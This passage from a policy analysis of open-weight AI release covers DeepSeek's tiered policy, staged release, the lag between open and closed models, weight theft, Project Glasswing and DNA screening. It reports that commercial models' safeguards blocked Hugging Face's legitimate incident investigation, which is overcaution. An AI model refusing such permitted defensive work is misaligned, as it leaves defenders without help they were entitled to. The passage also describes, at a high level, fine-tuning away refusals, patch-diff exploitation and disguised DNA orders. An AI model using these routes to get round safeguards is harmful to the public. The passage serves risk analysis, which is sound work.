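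Developers can correct for this by also comparing a model with a fixed level, as OpenAI did with High, or with the open-weight models of a year or two earlier. Neither comparison solves the problem for a company acting alone, because experts disagree about where serious danger begins, and once a rival has published a model above that level, holding back a similar one achieves little. Still, a fixed level gives everyone a way to judge whether the whole series of releases has gone too far, whereas marginal risk measures what a developer's own release would change.

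### DeepSeek's release policy

DeepSeek combined the two approaches in a 12-page policy summary posted on its website on December 3, 2026. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), observers called it the first Chinese policy on the risks of leading AI models to be written specifically for open weights. DeepSeek says in the summary that it remains committed to publishing weights.

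DeepSeek's policy covers four areas of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control over AI. The company approves hosting and publication separately, so a model cleared for its website and API is not automatically cleared for download. *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*, a Beijing News report (赵, 2026), lists three questions that the company asks in order: what the model can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether the protections available for that type of release can reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

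The answer to the last question differs by channel, so the company promises to test a second time, with its hosted protections off, every model it plans to publish. It then places the model in one of three tiers for each area of risk. Overall benchmark rankings don't count, since a generally mediocre model may still lead in one dangerous field.

| Tier | Ability in the area of risk | Conditions for publishing the weights |
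|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below leading closed models | Red-line analysis, measures to reduce the risk, tests without hosted safeguards, consideration of a phased release, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or above leading closed models | No publication unless the red-line analysis shows a documented safety margin; the committee must also approve |

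The five *red lines* across the four areas are fixed limits on acceptable risk, taken from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Each accounts for where the model will run, who might cause the harm, and which abilities would make it possible. If the remaining risk is too high, DeepSeek can pause the release, substitute another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, as 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) reports. Removing an ability resembles what Moonshot and Tencent tried with hacking data.

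This design deals with the main weakness of marginal risk. A model in L1 can't raise the highest level of ability among open-weight models because a stronger model is already public. A model that would match or raise that level falls into L2 or L3, where DeepSeek has to check it against the red lines as well as compare it with its rivals.

The tiers would probably not have stopped DeepSeek's recent releases. Concordia AI found V4 Pro 0813 less capable than the best open-weight models in every area it tested, which would put the model in L1 for all of them. The policy matters for a future model that catches up with the best open-weight models in at least one area.

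Press accounts describe tests with the hosted safeguards off but don't mention fine-tuning the model to find the worst case, the step that raised gpt-oss's score from zero to above the experts'. Testing whether a model is inclined to cause harm matters for loss of control, but a reassuring result is a weak reason to release the weights if the worry is deliberate misuse, because a user can train a reluctant model to comply.

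Enforcement depends on DeepSeek. The company separates the teams that test models from those that release them, and it promises to release each model with a statement of the risks it assessed and its reasons for publishing. But ChinaTechNews notes that the policy uses expert judgment instead of numerical limits and doesn't commit the company to publishing its full analysis for top-tier models. The ethics committee has at least seven members from teams including management, product and operations, and it can choose whether to invite outside experts. In *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, 刘 (2026) doubts that companies will always keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

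It is unclear whether the policy still stands. On December 4, a day after the summary appeared, the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) noticed that it was gone from DeepSeek's website. Guancha's report, *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), relied on copies that social media users had saved. The document is almost certainly genuine, because TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) linked to a copy on DeepSeek's own server. DeepSeek does not appear to have explained the removal or put the summary back, and ChinaTechNews later described the policy as current without mentioning the removal. The company may have taken the summary down to correct a detail or because it had changed its mind, and the tiers are not a reliable commitment until it says which.

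### Releasing a model in stages

Tests before release can't cover everything that millions of users will try. In a *staged release*, the developer widens access step by step and watches what happens while it can still stop widening it.

A developer might first offer hosted access to vetted users. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave to selected organizations to find and repair flaws in their software. Such access shows a developer what skilled people can do with the model, but little about what criminals would attempt. Hosted access for the general public fills some of that gap, because the provider can see which harmful requests people make and how they try to get around the safeguards.

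Hosted fine-tuning shows what people want to turn the model into. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer who offers it as a step toward releasing the weights would normally leave the training data unrestricted, in order to see realistic misuse. They think malicious users would then have little reason to disguise what they are doing. That seems optimistic, because a careful criminal who expects the weights to become public can wait a few months and fine-tune the model privately. A trial period with little visible misuse is therefore weak evidence that serious attackers aren't interested.

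A developer can also let vetted researchers examine the model's weights and internal activity under controlled conditions. If they find that a safeguard is easy to remove, the developer can fix it or decide not to release the weights.

Some technical arrangements fall between hosting a model and letting users download it, and give users part of what they would get from the weights. In a *split model*, some layers run on the user's machine and the rest on the developer's server. The user can't run the model without the server, so the developer can monitor how much people use it and cut them off. But the two parts must exchange data for every token, which slows the model. An attacker may also be able to reconstruct the hidden layers, particularly if they are a small part of the model. Casper and colleagues report that nobody knows how much harder reconstruction gets as the model grows or more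 of it stays hidden.

*Hardware locking* makes a model run only on approved chips. It would let the developer see whether people can use the model on their own premises without passing it on, but it requires specialized secure equipment that many users don't have. A developer could also publish encrypted weights that people can use only with inputs the developer has encrypted for them. This is currently practical only for models with tens of millions of weights, thousands of times fewer than gpt-oss-120b has. Casper and colleagues expect both methods to be useful in niche applications at best. For most developers, hosted fine-tuning is the last realistic step before releasing the weights.

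Thinking Machines argues for releasing models in stages, but it put Inkling through few of them. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the full weights were available at launch, along with hosted fine-tuning. The company held back only Inkling-Small's weights until it had finished testing. Releasing Inkling's weights at launch is consistent with the company's view that the model added little risk, but it meant that nothing learned in the public stages could change that decision.

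The company also admits that it hasn't worked out what evidence should justify moving to the next stage or what should halt the process. Those rules matter more than the number of stages. If a developer has already announced a date for releasing the weights and hasn't said what would make it cancel, it may find it hard to act on what it learns during the trial period.

### When the developer never plans to publish

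A company that keeps its weights private has less reason to run a worst-case test, since it can rely on its filters while the model stays on its servers. But someone who steals the weights has the same access as someone who downloads a published model, so the test also estimates how much harm a theft could do.

Two hosted models could do equally well in ordinary safety tests even if fine-tuning for harm would add little to the first model's capabilities but enable the second to help beginners make a biological weapon. Customers would notice no difference, but the second model would need much stronger protection against theft. Its owner could find that out only by testing a copy fine-tuned for harm.

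Closed-weight developers already have much of what they need to estimate the harm if their weights were stolen. In the gpt-oss study, OpenAI used a version of o3 without the usual refusals to estimate what attackers could get from o3 by evading its safeguards. Training that version further in the dangerous field would let the company estimate the harm from theft.

A developer testing for the risk of stolen weights should assume a stronger attacker than OpenAI did when it tested gpt-oss. A group that can steal weights from a leading company may well be a state, with far more money and expertise.

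Policies like DeepSeek's make such tests more important. If a model is too dangerous to publish, the company can still offer it through its website and API, where the company controls who uses the model and how. Withholding the weights makes the copy on the company's servers more valuable to a thief, because nobody can download anything comparable.

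## Security, delay and defences outside the model

When a developer keeps a dangerous model closed, other developers usually release the weights of a comparable model within months. The *open-weight lag* is the time between a closed model reaching an ability and an open-weight model matching it. People who protect software, laboratories and bank accounts can use that time to prepare. How much it helps depends on how long the lag is and how fast they work.

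### How long the lag is

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest general estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones, using an index that combines many tests. For each major open-weight model, Raschka measured the time between the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high and the day the open model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on November 4, 2026, 64 days after the release of Claude Fable 5.1, whose score it matched.

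By December 3 the same model was 93 days behind, because nobody had released a better open model. The 64-day figure is more useful to defenders, since that is how long they had between the release of Fable 5.1 and the release of an open model at its level. The 93-day figure measures how dated the best open model is, and it grows daily until someone releases a better one.

Other researchers find longer lags, particularly for hacking. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) averages the gap over the first months of 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (UK AISI) and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) look only at hacking. *Open-weight models* (Epoch AI) adds a test of visual reasoning that uses photos of half-built IKEA furniture.

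| Ability | Open-weight model | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, early 2026 | Average of the leaders | 4 months | Edwards and Emberson |
| General, November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days | Raschka |
| General, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo, the best American one | 175 days | Raschka |
| Hacking, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months | AISI |
| Hacking, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months | Lee and Barry |
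| Furniture assembly, September 2026 | Not named | About 7 months | Epoch AI |

The two hacking estimates come from different tests, so they don't show that the lag grew between June and October. AISI's own measurements suggest that the lag shrank over a longer period, having been 6–10 months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

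Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones depend heavily on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4–6 months on tests with public questions and 8–10 months on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably more accurate. All of these estimates start from the day a closed model became available, but its developer may have had the ability earlier and could have used that extra time to warn people.

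None of them measures biology. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking results, so those results don't establish that the world has four to seven months to prepare for a biological threat.

### Why the lag is longer for some tasks

GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it on short hacking exercises, but it only matched one released almost seven months before it on a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours. The security company Irregular saw a similar pattern in Kimi K3. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* attributes the gap less to a lack of basic security knowledge than to difficulty sustaining a long operation and recovering from setbacks.

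*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the widest gap between Kimi K3 and the strongest models in building complete exploits. Given 41 recent flaws in the engine that runs web programs in Chrome, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice, while the strongest models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. In the simulated network attack, Kimi K3 reached the end in 1 of 10 attempts, and the two best closed models did so in 6 and 7.

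An attacker who can keep trying may not care much about that difference. If each attempt succeeds one time in ten and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

That is about what the best closed models achieve in a single attempt. This calculation holds only because the simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. On a well-monitored network, the failed attempts would probably expose the attacker, so better monitoring makes an unreliable model much less useful to them.

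### Protecting the weights from theft

Theft can eliminate the lag, because the thief has the model immediately, and so does everyone else if the thief publishes it. The RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024) provides the usual measure of protection, with five security levels defined by the kind of attacker a developer can probably stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough budget for one operation |
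|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | $1 billion |

The measures needed to reach SL3 are mostly good corporate practice, such as limiting which employees can access the weights and logging every copy. SL5 requires protections that AI companies can't simply buy.

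One useful measure takes advantage of the weights' size. The answers that a model sends to customers are small, while the weights of a leading model take up hundreds of gigabytes, so a developer can limit how fast data leaves the machines that hold them. At one megabyte per second, copying a 750-gigabyte model would take

750,000 megabytes ÷ 1 megabyte per second = 750,000 seconds ≈ 8.7 days

Limiting how fast data can leave a company's network can give security staff more than a week to notice a theft of the weights, instead of a couple of hours. The limit does not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk. It also slows the company's own work, so companies are tempted to make exceptions.

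Security against theft matters only for weights that a developer intends to keep private. It can't delay others' access to the same capabilities for longer than competitors need to build an equivalent model.

### Imitation, chips and release choices

Competitors need less time to match a closed model if they can train on its answers. Developers can ban suspicious accounts, verify customers' identities and hide the model's detailed reasoning, but they can't stop selling answers. The campaigns that Anthropic reported averaged fewer than 700 exchanges per account (16 million exchanges over 24,000 accounts), which a busy programmer could easily match. A provider therefore has to look for links between accounts, as Anthropic did.

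Imitation may also pass on some abilities better than others. The Decoder links Kimi K3's weak exploit results to American accusations that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's models. A model trained on another model's answers may do well on familiar questions but worse on long tasks where it has to recover from its own mistakes. But Moonshot may instead have given the model little practice at hacking. Kimi K3.1 Pro did far better on Moonshot's own exploit test after further training, even with much of the hacking data removed. So even if imitation caused the weakness, more training quickly overcame much of it.

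Chip controls restrict the other ingredient, computing power. According to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026), 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Chinese companies have made up some of the difference by renting chips in other countries. Since November 19, 2026, American rules have required a license for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*). Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot would expect the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this overseas access entirely (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026).

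If that happened, the lag would probably grow, since Chinese companies publish the best open models. The rules wouldn't affect models that people have already downloaded. They might even encourage publication, because a company with too few chips to serve its customers can release the weights and let others run the model.

The lag also depends on a few companies' release decisions. By Raschka's measure, the best American open model trails the best Chinese one by about three months. If Chinese developers stopped publishing their strongest models, the lag could quickly become about twice as long. Z.ai's two-week delay for GLM-5.3 was a small step in this direction, and DeepSeek's tiers would be a larger one if the company applies them.

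Governments have far more influence over these decisions before publication than after it. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed* (Wei, 2026) reports that American policymakers have also proposed restricting Chinese open models. Such restrictions could keep law-abiding American companies from using the models, but they wouldn't take a copy away from a criminal.

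### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic tried to use the lag. It judged Claude Mythos Preview too good at hacking for general release and gave it to about 50 organizations that build or maintain important software, so they could look for flaws in their own code before attackers had an equally capable model.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on May 22 that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in a previous version with the help of an earlier Claude model. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 *open-source* projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. At the time of the report, it had told the maintainers, who are often volunteers, about an estimated 530 serious flaws, and they had fixed 75.

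After the model identifies a possible flaw, a security firm usually tries to reproduce it and, if it's real, reports it to the software's maintainers. They write and release a fix, called a patch, which everyone who uses the software then has to install. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for the open-source projects. On November 2, the totals were:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
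| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without review | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

After almost seven months, maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported and under 2% of the candidate flaws. The 94% confirmation rate suggests that most candidates are real bugs, though it includes flaws that somebody had already reported and ones that maintainers don't think are worth fixing. More than half of the reports went to maintainers without outside review. Nobody knows how many users have installed the 629 patches.

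Even 629 is disputed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings. VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, had traced 442 officially numbered flaws to Anthropic. An official number doesn't prove that a patch exists, but this count suggests that the ledger is incomplete and that the true number of patches is probably well above 217. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, noticed a similar mismatch in September, when Anthropic's totals showed 421 patches and the ledger showed 202.

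Garrity also found that, among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical severity, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports from a newer Anthropic scanning service and rated another six as low severity. Checking a wrong report takes time that a volunteer could spend on a real flaw. Some maintainers had already asked Anthropic in the spring to slow down.

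Attackers have so far used only two of the 442 numbered flaws, by VulnCheck's count. VulnCheck sees this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. The low count could also mean that the patches came in time, or that attackers had easier ways in. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. If he is right, attackers already had comparable tools and the head start was smaller than Anthropic believed.

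Glasswing gave some defenders a head start, mainly those who could repair their own code. Mozilla is the clearest case. Anthropic says that companies used another of its models to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, because they didn't have to wait for volunteers. For open-source software, the head start ended before most of the work was done. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, judged in the fall that GLM-5.3 had reached the level that made Mythos seem alarming in April. By then, GLM-5.3's weights had been public for over a month.

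### The race after a patch

A patch can also help attackers. Developers of open-source software usually publish the repaired code before the update reaches users. An attacker can compare the old code with the new, find the flaw, and attack everyone who still has the old version.

In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) report a controlled experiment in which the open model GLM-5.3 turned Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet shipped into working attacks on six versions of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. Visiting a malicious web page was enough to let the attacker take files from the user's computer. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, points out that a real attacker would still have to set up the page and get people to visit it, but that is routine work for criminals.

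The time between repairing the code and updating users' machines therefore matters as much as the time needed to find the flaw. By convention, researchers keep a flaw secret for up to 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch appears. Those periods made sense when few people could build an attack quickly. Kimi K3.1 Pro came 64 days after the closed model it matched, which is shorter than the 90-day wait. Anthropic plans to move to 30 days for serious flaws in January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). But a shorter deadline puts more pressure on maintainers, and if they miss it, attackers learn of a flaw that has no patch.

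### How an open model helped Hugging Face

Open weights can also help defenders, as the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face showed. The intruder used a malicious dataset to run commands on one of the company's servers, stole credentials and spread through several internal systems over a weekend.

Press accounts differ on what the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did in response to the attack. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face used it to detect and understand the attack, while the headline of Wei's opinion piece says it stopped the attack. Hugging Face's own *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a narrower role. The break-in was first flagged by the company's monitoring system, which sorts security alerts using a language model that the company doesn't name. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2 to analyze the record of what the intruder had done. The company ended the attack by closing the security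 holes, rebuilding the affected machines and replacing stolen credentials.

Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, from DeepLearning.AI, identifies these models as Claude Opus and Fable, but Hugging Face's post doesn't name any. The company then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished the work in hours, when it would normally take days. Running the model locally also meant that the company didn't have to send the stolen credentials in the record to an outside service.

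The incident is good evidence that some defenders need a capable model they control, but it doesn't show that the model has to be open to everyone. A provider could vet security teams in advance and loosen the safeguards for them. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports that in October Anthropic merged Glasswing and its existing verification program into three tiers of access. But a small company that discovers a break-in may not already be vetted, and may not want to send its passwords to anyone, though it may also lack the hardware to run a model the size of GLM-5.2.

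Price is another advantage. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised rates, a full attempt at its simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. At the lower prices, a school or town council could afford to test its own network far more often, but a criminal could also afford to probe it more often.

Lambert argues that open models provide balance between attackers and defenders, and wrote in the fall that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April. A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October made him less confident. He still expects people to cope, but only through an expensive change in how the software industry works. The rise in disclosures is ambiguous evidence, because successful defenders would also find and disclose more vulnerabilities.

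### Screening DNA orders

Someone who wants to build a virus from a published genetic sequence usually needs synthetic DNA, which specialized companies make to order. These companies can check orders regardless of whether the customer got help from Claude, a modified open model or a textbook.

A customer submits a DNA sequence, and the company's software compares it with sequences from dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins. It also compares the proteins that the DNA would produce, since different DNA can encode the same protein. If the software finds a match, an employee checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate reason to order the sequence. The company may fill an order from a vaccine laboratory but should refuse one from an unknown buyer without an institution.

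Tests have found serious gaps in the screening of nucleic acid orders. Edison, Toner and Esvelt (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Current Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, used simple disguises to order pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 filled the order. Screening with this record would stop only careless buyers. Buyers can also choose their supplier, so one company that doesn't screen can undo much of the benefit of screening by others.

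Screening software can improve quickly, though. In *Strengthening Nucleic Acid Biosecurity Screening against Generative Protein Design Tools* (2025), Wittmann and colleagues used AI to redesign known toxins so that their sequences looked unfamiliar, and many of the designs got past the software. Developers then updated it, and the new versions caught on average about 97% of the designs most likely to work. That figure is an estimate, because the researchers used computer predictions to judge which designs would work and didn't make the toxins.

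### Detecting outbreaks and checking identity

If screening fails, early detection limits how far a disease spreads. Laboratories can look for a virus in sewage, which contains traces from people who haven't seen a doctor. In 2022 British scientists found poliovirus in London's sewage, and health authorities offered booster vaccines to children aged one to nine before the city had a confirmed case of paralysis. The scientists knew to look for poliovirus, but an engineered virus might be unfamiliar. To detect it, they would have to sequence all the genetic material in a sample and look for anything that is growing fast. That costs more and needs many sites to give useful warning.

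Checking identity protects against fraud in a similar way. AI can imitate a manager's writing or voice, but it can't use a physical security key the manager carries. The key also checks the website's address, so it won't work on a convincing fake. Monitoring can catch some of the remaining fraud. In one case at a bank in the Glasswing program, a criminal took over a customer's email account and used fake phone calls to back up a request for a $1.5 million transfer. Anthropic, which sells Mythos Preview, says the model helped the bank detect and stop the transfer.

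### How far resilience can go

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but think people and organizations will determine how quickly its effects are felt, and they want institutions reformed to cope.

Narayanan and Kapoor explained earlier, in *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024), why they don't want to rely on the model itself. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster, and the email may be harmless until somebody adds a malicious link. An email filter can examine the link, so it is better placed to stop the fraud. This argument is strongest for open weights, because the filter still works if the attacker has removed every safeguard from the model.

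It also fits software well. One repair can protect millions of machines at almost no extra cost, and it stays in place when a stronger model appears. But slow organizational change can also hold back defenders. A criminal group can adopt a new model in an afternoon, while a hospital may need months to update its equipment. Glasswing's partners and Anthropic found flaws very quickly, but the steps that depended on people were slow.

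Some attacks are also much easier to mount than to stop. An attacker needs to release a virus only once, whereas defenders have to detect it, develop a vaccine and get it to billions of people. After Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, the first fully tested vaccines took about eleven months to win approval in Western countries. That was exceptionally fast, yet a lag of a few months would not have given defenders enough time. For biology, resilience can reduce the damage but can't replace measures that make an attack harder to start, such as DNA screening and leaving the most dangerous knowledge out of open models.

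## Dividing research effort when future openness is uncertain

Governments, foundations and companies have to decide which safety research to fund before they know whether attackers will be able to download the most capable models. A team could spend two years improving hosted filters, only to find that criminals can run equally good models on their own machines. Work on making safeguards hard to remove could also prove unnecessary if nobody publishes a model dangerous enough to need them. This uncertainty alone doesn't justify funding a little of everything.

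### Three futures

The *frontier* means the most capable models at a given time. Over the next few years, access to it could develop in three ways:

- **The frontier stays closed.** Developers keep the weights of their best models private and secure, and open-weight models stay too far behind to help attackers much.
- **Open weights follow after a lag.** Open-weight models match each dangerous ability within months, as they now do for hacking.
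- **Frontier weights are open or stolen.** Attackers get the best models about as soon as paying customers do.

The answer may differ by danger, and a single theft of model weights could suddenly turn either of the first two futures into the last one.

### A worked example

Suppose a funder is choosing between hosted safeguards, data filtering and defenses outside the model. All figures here are invented. Each value is the amount of harm a measure would prevent, in arbitrary units, if it got the whole budget.

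| Future | Probability | Hosted safeguards | Data filtering | Outside defenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier stays closed | 0.4 | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| Open weights follow after a lag | 0.4 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Frontier weights are open or stolen | 0.2 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Expected value | | 6.2 | 5.4 | 5.2 |

Hosted safeguards do best while attackers have to go through the developer's server. They keep half their value in the middle future because they still protect people until an open model catches up. The expected value multiplies each figure by its probability and adds the results. For hosted safeguards, that is

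0.4 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 6.2

If returns are constant, so that the last dollar spent on a measure does as much good as the first, the funder should put the whole budget into hosted safeguards. Moving a tenth of it to filtering would gain 0.54 and lose 0.62, so splitting the budget lowers the expected result even though the funder is unsure which future will occur.

### When hedging makes sense

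A funder may care more about avoiding a terrible outcome than about the average outcome. One way to express this is *regret*, the difference between what a choice achieves in a given future and what the best choice for that future would have achieved. If the frontier weights leak, a funder who put everything into hosted safeguards gets 1 instead of 8, a regret of 7.

| Future | Hosted safeguards | Data filtering | Outside defenses |
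|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier stays closed | 0 | 6 | 7 |
| Open weights follow after a lag | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Frontier weights are open or stolen | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Largest regret | 7 | 6 | 7 |

A funder who has to back a single measure and wants the smallest worst regret should choose filtering. One who can split the budget can cut the largest regret further, to 3.5, by spending half on hosted safeguards and half on outside defenses. This lowers the expected value only from 6.2 to 5.7, which seems a small loss for the added protection. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses the same rule to choose how an AI company should divide its computing power before anyone knows how well safety research works. The rule's weakness is that it ignores probabilities, so the result would be the same if the chance of a leak were one in a thousand.

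Diminishing returns are a more ordinary reason to hedge. The first few people working on a neglected problem usually achieve more than the hundredth person on a popular one. Suppose a measure's value grows with the square root of the effort, so that four times the effort does twice the good. The funder then chooses the shares *h*, *f* and *o* to maximize

6.2√h + 5.4√f + 5.2√o

At the best division, one more dollar does equally good work everywhere, since otherwise the funder could gain by moving it. An extra dollar on a measure with expected value *v* and share *x* adds an amount proportional to v/√x. Making these equal means that √x is proportional to v, so the shares follow the squared expected values. Hosted safeguards get

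6.2² ÷ (6.2² + 5.4² + 5.2²) ≈ 41%

The table shows how the division changes if the probabilities of the closed and open futures trade places.

| Probabilities (closed, lag, open) | Hosted safeguards | Data filtering | Outside defenses | With constant returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 41% | 31% | 29% | Everything to hosted safeguards |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 21% | 38% | 41% | Everything to outside defenses |

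With constant returns, small changes in the estimated probabilities can change the whole plan. If the probability of the middle future stays at 0.4 and that of a closed frontier falls from 0.4 to just under 0.33, filtering becomes the best choice. Below 0.30, outside defenses become the best choice. Nobody can estimate these probabilities that precisely. With square-root returns, the same change only lowers the share for hosted safeguards from 41% to about 30%, so a funder who is somewhat wrong about the future loses little.

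The chance to learn is another good reason to hedge. If the funder could find out which future was coming before spending anything, it would always pick the best measure and expect

0.4 × 10 + 0.4 × 6 + 0.2 × 8 = 8.0

That is 1.8 more than the best it can do without knowing. No funder can have that certainty, but it can hold some money back until it knows more, or pay for small projects that show how well a measure works. Small projects also keep experienced people in a field, so it can grow quickly if it turns out to matter.

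### What the example leaves out

The example assumes the funder is the only one spending money, but companies already pay for hosted safeguards to protect their own products. Suppose companies have put 20 units of effort into hosted safeguards and none into the other measures, and a foundation has 10 units to add. With the original probabilities and square-root returns, the best division of all 30 units would give hosted safeguards the largest share, about 12. They already have 20, so the foundation should put all 10 of its units into the other measures, with about 5.2 for filtering and 4.8 for outside defenses.

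The probabilities also depend partly on what people fund, so a funder can't treat them as fixed. Better security against theft makes a closed frontier more likely. If it moved 0.1 of probability from the open future to the closed one, the expected value of hosted safeguards would rise from 6.2 to 7.1. Successful research on filtering or outside defenses could instead lead to more open models. Thinking Machines, for example, plans to choose the most open form of release that the evidence supports, and it expects that a model too risky to open today could become safe enough as defenses improve. More open models wouldn't necessarily be a bad result, since they would arrive in a better-prepared world.

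Some measures help only if enough people adopt them. If only half of DNA suppliers screen their orders, for example, society may get much less than half of the benefit. Filtering has a similar problem when a rival publishes an unfiltered model. The first dollars spent on such measures may do less than later ones, which is the opposite of the square-root assumption. That favors making either a serious effort or none.

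Safety measures also differ in how long they take to deploy. A developer can retrain a hosted filter and switch it on for every user within days, but a training-data filter that is ready a month after training starts can't be used until the next model. By the time everyone agrees that frontier weights will be open, developers may already have trained those models. A funder that wants to wait until future openness is clearer should therefore delay work on the measures that are quick to deploy and start early on the slow ones, such as data filtering, disease monitoring and secure hardware.

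Gan's model also gives a reason to act early, because safety knowledge that a company gains at the start reduces the danger at every later stage. In the cases tested, committing to a fixed division of effort before knowing how well safety research works had little downside, unless the safety work also sped up the development of more capable models. The model covers a single company and doesn't include open weights, so it supports starting early in general but doesn't help choose between the measures in the example.

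### The case for the leading closed developers

New dangers tend to appear first where the most capable models are. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face began with an experimental model in OpenAI's tests, and neither a filter for customers nor a safeguard for downloaded models would have prevented it. If open-weight models follow a few months later, research at the leading closed developers also gives everyone else time to prepare for the faults it uncovers and explains.

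Some prominent proposals would put much more effort into safety research at leading AI companies. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants these companies to devote a minimum share of their computing power to transparent safety research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued for slowing development and using the extra time for such research. Both proposals rest on the view that what happens inside a few companies matters most, though neither includes the claim that work on open models is unimportant.

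Gan tried to estimate how much an AI company could lower its risk by moving computing power to safety. In the model's starting scenario, a company uses 50% of its computing power to make models more capable, 45% to serve customers and 5% for safety, and has a 75% chance of disastrously losing control of its AI within 18 months. Moving computing power from customers to safety, mostly early on, lowers the chance to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. These figures depend on assumptions about risk that nobody can check, and Gan presents them as a scenario, but they show why people who expect a loss of control soon would want to concentrate on the companies most likely to cause it.

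This position is stronger than the example's hosted-safeguards column suggests. Account checks are almost useless once weights are public, but better ways to audit a model or train it to be honest can also help developers of open models. The main difficulty for outside funders is access, because a company decides which researchers can study its newest models and what they may publish. The company also has the money and motive to do much of this work itself. Outside money probably adds most where a company would otherwise be judging its own conduct.

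### The case for safeguards that survive release

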